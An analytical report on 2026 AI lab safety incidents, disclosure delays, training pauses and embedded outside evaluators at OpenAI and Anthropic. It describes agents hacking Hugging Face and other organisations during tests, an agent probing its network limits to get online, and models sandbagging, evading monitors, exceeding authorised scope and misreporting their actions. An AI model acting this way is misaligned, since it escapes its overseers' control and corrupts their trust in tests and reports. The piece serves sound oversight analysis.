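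Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to look for such cases. Anthropic did not find its fourth case until August.

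| Incident | Access | Disclosure | Delay from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI's earlier use of Hugging Face users' accounts | 26 May | Technical report, 26 August | 92 days |
| OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal | June | Australian government told on 10 September | 72 to 101 days |
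| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Public told on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

In the incident in the second row, agents in unrelated research used exposed credentials to create files and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that its models had accessed a few accounts in other tests, so the public may have had a hint of this before August.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. No dates were given for the breaches, so it is unclear how long Meta took to disclose them.

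Three of the four delays in the table are longer than two months, and the short one is for the only attack that the victim had already announced. A legal deadline for reporting could shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but not the time a company takes to notice an intrusion, which accounts for most or much of the delay in OpenAI's cases.

### One company's failure or the industry's

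OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators also called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it "might be the last one we get".

There is good evidence that the attack reflects a problem across the whole industry, although it also suits OpenAI to present it that way. Anthropic and Meta also had breaches during testing, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Testing a model's hacking skills requires letting it hack something. Any company that rewards models for solving hard problems, and sometimes gives them impossible ones, could also end up teaching them to cheat.

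OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. More capable models did not make it necessary to handle the warnings this way. A slower restart or better communication between teams might have prevented the attack, even with the same model and the same flawed test.

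The behaviour therefore seems to be an industry-wide problem, but OpenAI was largely responsible for failing to stop it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Meta would have responded better to the same alerts. The Hugging Face attack was much larger than anything else OpenAI had found in its own tests by late July.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that it published a lot. Its technical report is 37 pages long and includes embarrassing details, such as the advice of 27 June, and the outside investigators published another 91 pages. If critics punish the company that publishes the most, other companies will publish less.

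But OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role in the attack secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI was much slower in the Medicare case, which is a better test of how it behaves when the victim hasn't gone public.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted in July that the attack raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Axios reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California later sued the company. OpenAI paused some training and delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

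### Why checks at launch come too late

Models mostly get system cards and outside tests when they launch. OpenAI had no plans to launch the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model might never have had either. OpenAI promises safeguards during development only for models that reach its "Critical" threshold.

These checks can miss risks even in a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could have tested the public version thoroughly and learned little about how it would behave in a cyber test, where OpenAI turns off the filters and gives the model different instructions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. That should reassure people who use ChatGPT, but the Hugging Face break-in happened without that setup.

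A hacking test with the safeguards off is risky, but companies can't leave them on because the test is supposed to measure what a model could do if someone removed them. Banning such tests would be unwise, since a company that skipped them would release models without knowing how dangerous they were. Arkansas's request that a court restrict advanced AI testing seems less strange after July, even if a general restriction would go too far.

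To protect people outside the company, a check would have to start before the test does. An inspector could examine the sandbox, confirm that someone has the authority to stop the run, and look at previous alerts before allowing a restart. On 7 July 2026, that inspector would have found a record of agents taking over an internal service and an alert from ten days earlier that had not stopped the test.

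## Launches delayed, limited or withdrawn in 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the Hugging Face attack, but that summer and autumn the company itself paused training twice, delayed GPT-6 Astra, withheld that model's strongest hacking abilities from most users, and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are some of the best evidence that internal accountability works, because each one slowed down a company that makes its money from new models.

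| Decision (2026) | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Paused staff access to a model built for long tasks (disclosed 20 July) | Failures during internal use | OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures |
| Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Smaller runs resumed first; a large run restarted on 28 August |
| Delayed GPT-6 Astra | Test results in early August | Launched on 3 September, with limits |
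| Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (announced 25 September) | An agent got online on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI kept working on the underlying model |

### The first pauses

In the first of these decisions, OpenAI paused its staff's limited access to a model it had trained for long tasks, apparently before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A persistent model can solve harder problems, but it also has more chances to do something nobody wanted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access because this model failed in new ways that its pre-launch tests had missed.

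OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, which is the purpose of internal checks. But it found the problem by using the model rather than by testing it first, which is fine for small failures but much too late for large ones.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

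OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Outsiders can't check these claims, but the 20% figure is plausible for a system that monitors a model continuously and uses other models to investigate anything suspicious.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It wrote those requirements itself and decided when it had met them. Neither of its accounts of the pause mentions an outside body that had to agree.

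### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

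The company acted before it was certain, as it should with a threshold like this one. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold.

However, the pause also shows that OpenAI had done some work on Astra without those controls. OpenAI can't know that a model is Critical until it has developed the model far enough to test. It was training Astra in July, when its research systems were weak enough for other agents to break out of them. It would be safer to apply the strict controls to any model that might plausibly cross the threshold, and to relax them if tests show that it hasn't.

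By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

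In the same document, OpenAI judged that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It launched Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI didn't give its original planned launch date, so it is hard to say how much of that time was delay.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. According to The Next Web (2026), the general version refuses to write programs that demonstrate a security flaw, and business customers can't use Astra until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted security teams later.

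The safeguards behind these limits can wrongly flag customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but the task stops for developers who connect to the model through their own software. Customers can see the limits on the released model for themselves, so these are much easier to verify than the pauses in training.

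Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch such requests.

OpenAI had promised to hold a Critical model until its safeguards were good enough, and it seems to have taken that promise seriously. But it gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and Astra's test results, so nobody can tell how long it would have held Astra if the same results had arrived in May.

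### What OpenAI knew at launch

The July attack made OpenAI worry about what a model might do by itself, as well as how criminals might use it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that the Hugging Face attackers had been taking, and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

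OpenAI can't be sure that Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, which limits how reassuring these results are. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. It succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

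OpenAI responds that it found these weaknesses mostly by instructing the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. Both points are fair. A model that can deceive its monitors when told to may never do so otherwise. Still, OpenAI was relying on good test results from a model it knew could manipulate test results. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

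Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. Williams didn't claim to have proof in the quoted remark, but he works on this problem and spoke under his own name. The launch went ahead despite the weakness that worried him.

Another critique, the LessWrong forum post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to OpenAI and Anthropic drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane tasks. This is a good objection to the 54,000 coding tasks, since a model could behave well in ordinary work and badly in the rare situation where it matters. It applies less to the tests with planted targets, which OpenAI based on a real attack.

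The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute's findings became public only after the rollout had begun. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but it did not mention them in either of its two September statements, and there is no sign that they changed the rollout. The findings also seem to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

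On 22 September, after launching Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, according to the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI is right to improve its tests and disclose the changes, but it based its decision to launch on the old versions.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the launch. The new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what users had authorised and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

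*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In testing, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report its actions accurately.

Jain described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a difficult task is finished. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also kept going and got around OpenAI's security, among other obstacles.

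Jain explained the decision to the press, but the reports do not say who made it. If OpenAI's usual process worked as written, its leaders stopped either on the Safety Advisory Group's advice or without it. Either would be a clear change from 2024, when staff felt that the company prioritized GPT-4o's launch date.

After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to block models for their behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a public example of the company doing so. The case only partly tests that promise because the model did badly in formal tests. In 2025 the formal results had looked good and only the human testers had doubts.

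Outsiders can't check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Companies don't normally publish system cards for models they never launch, and the press reports give neither the model's scores nor the score it needed. It seems unlikely that OpenAI cited safety to hide another reason for the delay, because it had to admit, on the eve of its annual developer conference, that its newest model was more deceptive than the one it was already selling.

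OpenAI plans to find out what caused the problem with the shelved model and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Cancelling a public release also doesn't prevent staff from using a model internally, where a model that exceeds its authority may do more damage.

OpenAI could wait because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The fallback plan for GPT-4o was similar, in that an older version was ready in case the new one failed. OpenAI also kept launching products that give agents more freedom. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, it added a section to the Astra system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model.

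### The September pause

A few days before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced a wider pause in its research, caused by a different model. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task with access only to a stored copy of the web. When it couldn't find the answer, it guessed that the question came from a well-known test and looked for that test's answers. It then probed its network restrictions, found a gap and put questions to a public chatbot.

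OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, much faster than anything the company managed in July. The response was worse. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

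OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts only a month earlier. If the rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its own limit by about two hours. OpenAI disclosed the delay itself, but the episode shows that a new procedure is of little use until people have practised it.

OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The pause seems to have covered only internal work, since OpenAI was introducing agents that run on Astra at the time. OpenAI also abandoned training the model that had got online. This costs more than a pause because the company loses what it had spent on the model.

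OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the agent that got online on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. One agent, for instance, had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Some readers may have thought these incidents prompted the pause, and embarrassment over them may have made the decision easier.

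OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further attacks on its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed what they found, and it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work was on hold for less than 11 days.

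OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. It had announced the pause while it was still in force, so anyone following the news in mid-October could reasonably have thought training was still on hold. The late announcement did no obvious harm, but it shows that outsiders can't tell from day to day whether a company has paused training.

After repairing its defences, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist. A day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)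 reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Whether a rival's launch would have changed anything

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after an incident. Its decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of foresight, because it based them on tests and made them before either model was known to have hurt anyone. Those two decisions don't show what the company would do if waiting meant losing customers to a competitor.

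Delaying a model was unusually easy for AI companies in September 2026. Lawmakers were pressing them to slow down, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace. A company that delayed a model could expect some credit for it and had less reason to fear that its closest rival would rush ahead. The incentives were different in 2024, when Florida alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day.

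The pauses, of two weeks or 11 days, were also probably too short for a competitor to overtake OpenAI. Anthropic says it has held a model back for longer, though its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder if a rival had released a more persistent agent that week and customers had started to switch. OpenAI would then have had to weigh the same test results against a growing loss of business. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that the model was close to passing, and a company that has never published its standard can lower it slightly without anyone outside noticing.

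OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If it publishes its pass mark before the next tests, outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI changes it when a competitor launches first.

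## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company would find it harder to lower a standard unnoticed if outsiders worked on its premises. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow this. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but only Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to fulfilling the promise.

### What the companies promised

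On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, in the essay that called for slower development. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give outside assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents to the public.

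Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a general case for outside assessment, arguing that outsiders can confirm the company's safety claims, catch its blind spots and give people more reason to trust its tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a reason for placing outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator there can read the secret material and tell the public what they conclude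 from it.

This is a good argument if the evaluator sees the material that matters and can report what it found. The companies also have a commercial motive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* points out that they present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

In private, both companies wanted more control than their promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would have made it hard for anyone to speak frankly to the evaluators.

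One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators already familiar to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

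METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. Withholding the architecture seems reasonable, because METR can learn a great deal without it about how a model behaves and how staff respond when it misbehaves.

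Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was redacted. This is a real improvement on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 20 October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

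But narrow categories can cover a lot of important evidence. In November, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in its study of automated research. It isn't clear whether the new terms governed that study, but any information that would help a competitor speed up its research is also evidence of how fast Anthropic's own research is going.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's system. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Anthropic starts new partners in a lower tier while it checks that they can keep secrets and do the work.

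SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier, with the weakest right to publish. It is also reviewing the most embarrassing material, the part of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters. Anthropic may have no better-qualified reviewer for this subject, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, if SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

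The third partner is Accenture, the consulting company, through its AI business Faculty. Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic announced the deal on 18 September, before the companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic described its newer partnerships as still at an early stage, with less access than METR has.

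### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company promising "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include monitoring systems, source code and saved versions of the models. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces long passages from the announcements, adds that the assessors can't read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

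The table compares METR's terms at the two companies with those of Apollo and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents |
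| Staff and internal messages | Staff encouraged to share information | Limited contacts; no Slack | Staff whom OpenAI selects; no Slack | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance; no Slack |
| Length | Under way by 15 October 2026 | A first phase on one run | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Money and resources | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
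| Redactions | Anthropic, within narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Publication | Risk assessments, without approval | Public reporting planned | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

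In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of the research teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company has some reason to check the people it lets into its systems, but if it can reject individuals without explanation, it can also keep out those who know best where to look for problems.

METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR decides what to look for in that run and which experiments to do. This should prevent a repeat of what happened in August, when OpenAI chose the first transcripts and the outside investigators discovered that most of the activity was missing. But METR can't follow a lead into another run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

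Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment after training. This work is useful because several of the launches described earlier depended on such tests. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), has a different job. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. A company that helps fix the models is also badly placed to judge whether they are safe.

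### What Apollo can find and publish

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and ask whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
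3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. These are good claims to test because they support one another. If the fourth is false, clean results on the second and third are much weaker evidence, since a model that can hide its reasoning might behave well only when it suspects a test. In the training behind the July attack, some agents were rewarded for solving tasks by probing the systems around them, which is an obvious counterexample to the first claim.

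However, Apollo must rely on evidence that OpenAI controls. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover much of what Apollo needs, since the first report is about OpenAI's training methods, which are valuable secrets.

OpenAI can then ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't do so "simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. For instance, Apollo could write that training had rewarded deception but might have to leave out the example that would convince a sceptic. Much of the evidence against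 a model is likely to be confidential, so OpenAI could usually give confidentiality as its reason even if it objected to the finding itself.

Under the strictest rule, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If an engineer mentioned that a team had ignored an alert, for example, Apollo could look for the alert in the monitoring records. If it found nothing there, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI could refuse.

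This rule makes some sense because staff can misremember or repeat rumours, and a damaging mistake in the report would hurt both Apollo and OpenAI. A formal attestation also puts the company on record, which makes a false answer riskier than a vague remark by a spokesperson. But interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down, which is also what Apollo will find hardest to confirm independently. Employees may also say less if Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to confirm their account.

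If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is the best safeguard in the agreement because it lets readers see when OpenAI declined to answer. A report with one refusal could still be convincing, but a dozen would give readers reason not to trust it. The safeguard's value will depend on how much Apollo can say about each question OpenAI declined to answer, since readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about training."

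### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say OpenAI promised employee-like access but delivered something much narrower. thezvi compares the agreements with Altman's pledge and finds short pilots and limited contacts. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, the advocate who had criticised Anthropic's policy, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow".

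Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, watched some of the negotiations before he left. Outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already made a public commitment. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote. All three former employees said the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they knew how such limits work in practice.

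OpenAI replies that norms for embedded assessment "have yet to be standardized" and that it developed its procedures with the assessors' input. It calls these agreements a first phase, to be followed by deeper work and more embedded engagements. In a footnote, it acknowledges that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI is right that no standard exists, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But Altman set a standard himself when he used the phrase "employee-like access". OpenAI also had an example to follow. In October, METR had published its own proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access, and Anthropic had announced its terms with METR a day later.

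Starting with a pilot is still sensible when neither side has done this before. thezvi welcomes the agreements because the work is useful, the organisations are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI links the agreements to September's White House accord, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent evaluators. The agreements may well satisfy that pledge but fall short of Altman's.

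The events before the July attack show how the missing access could help. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a forbidden message board, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about it. An outsider who could read Slack and talk to anyone might have heard about the board and asked who else knew, while one studying a single training run with a list of approved contacts would probably have missed it.

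### Payment and repeat business

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially, yet it pays its own evaluator, Accenture, directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that the system should not work this way. The company justifies the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent, and says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. With a pooled fund, an evaluator that upset one company would not lose its income.

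On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter demanding that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers said that, at a minimum, a frontier AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings.

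These conditions allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fixed fee. The ban on other business is more awkward for Accenture, which earns money by helping companies adopt AI. Accenture will also work with other developers in the same role, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Working with several developers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but gives it little reason to publish something that would frighten customers away from AI in general.

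METR is more financially independent. It takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and by some public money, including from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The companies do give it free access to their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubts its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

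Sacks's objection deserves more attention than a question about fees, because METR and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement, and people may go easy on friends even if they aren't paid. The best evidence against such leniency is METR's November review, in which METR wrote that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, a criticism a friendly reviewer could easily have left out.

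Evaluators may also hope to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models repeatedly. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits the organisation to preventing a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, which could easily happen if developers chose the most lenient evaluator. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

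Some evidence suggests that an unwelcome result does not end an evaluator's relationship with a company. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that beat the human baselines. OpenAI invited Apollo in for four months anyway. But a company may find an alarming score less unwelcome than a report that its managers broke their own rules, and OpenAI hasn't asked Apollo to investigate whether its managers have done so.

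Goodfire has another possible conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessment would still be hard to trust if the client might make another offer after reading it.

### Staff and secrets

Evaluation organizations need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a developer or may want to. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI before campaigning for audits, knows from experience how a developer operates. That experience can also leave a person with friends at the company, and an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to soften criticism.

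The companies worry more about secrets moving in the other direction. They have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it much harder to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Anthropic has chosen a milder protection, under which METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

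Companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit holding the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target. But some existing contracts forbid evaluators to publish any confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw. A company can use such a clause to protect its reputation as well as its secrets.

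Technology can solve part of this problem. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally has to show the company its questions, and the company could then train the model to answer them. Companies could avoid this by handing over the model's weights, but they almost never do. In August 2026 AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing Google's secrets. The method relied on agreed redactions to the code and on hardware that can prove which software it is running, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains.

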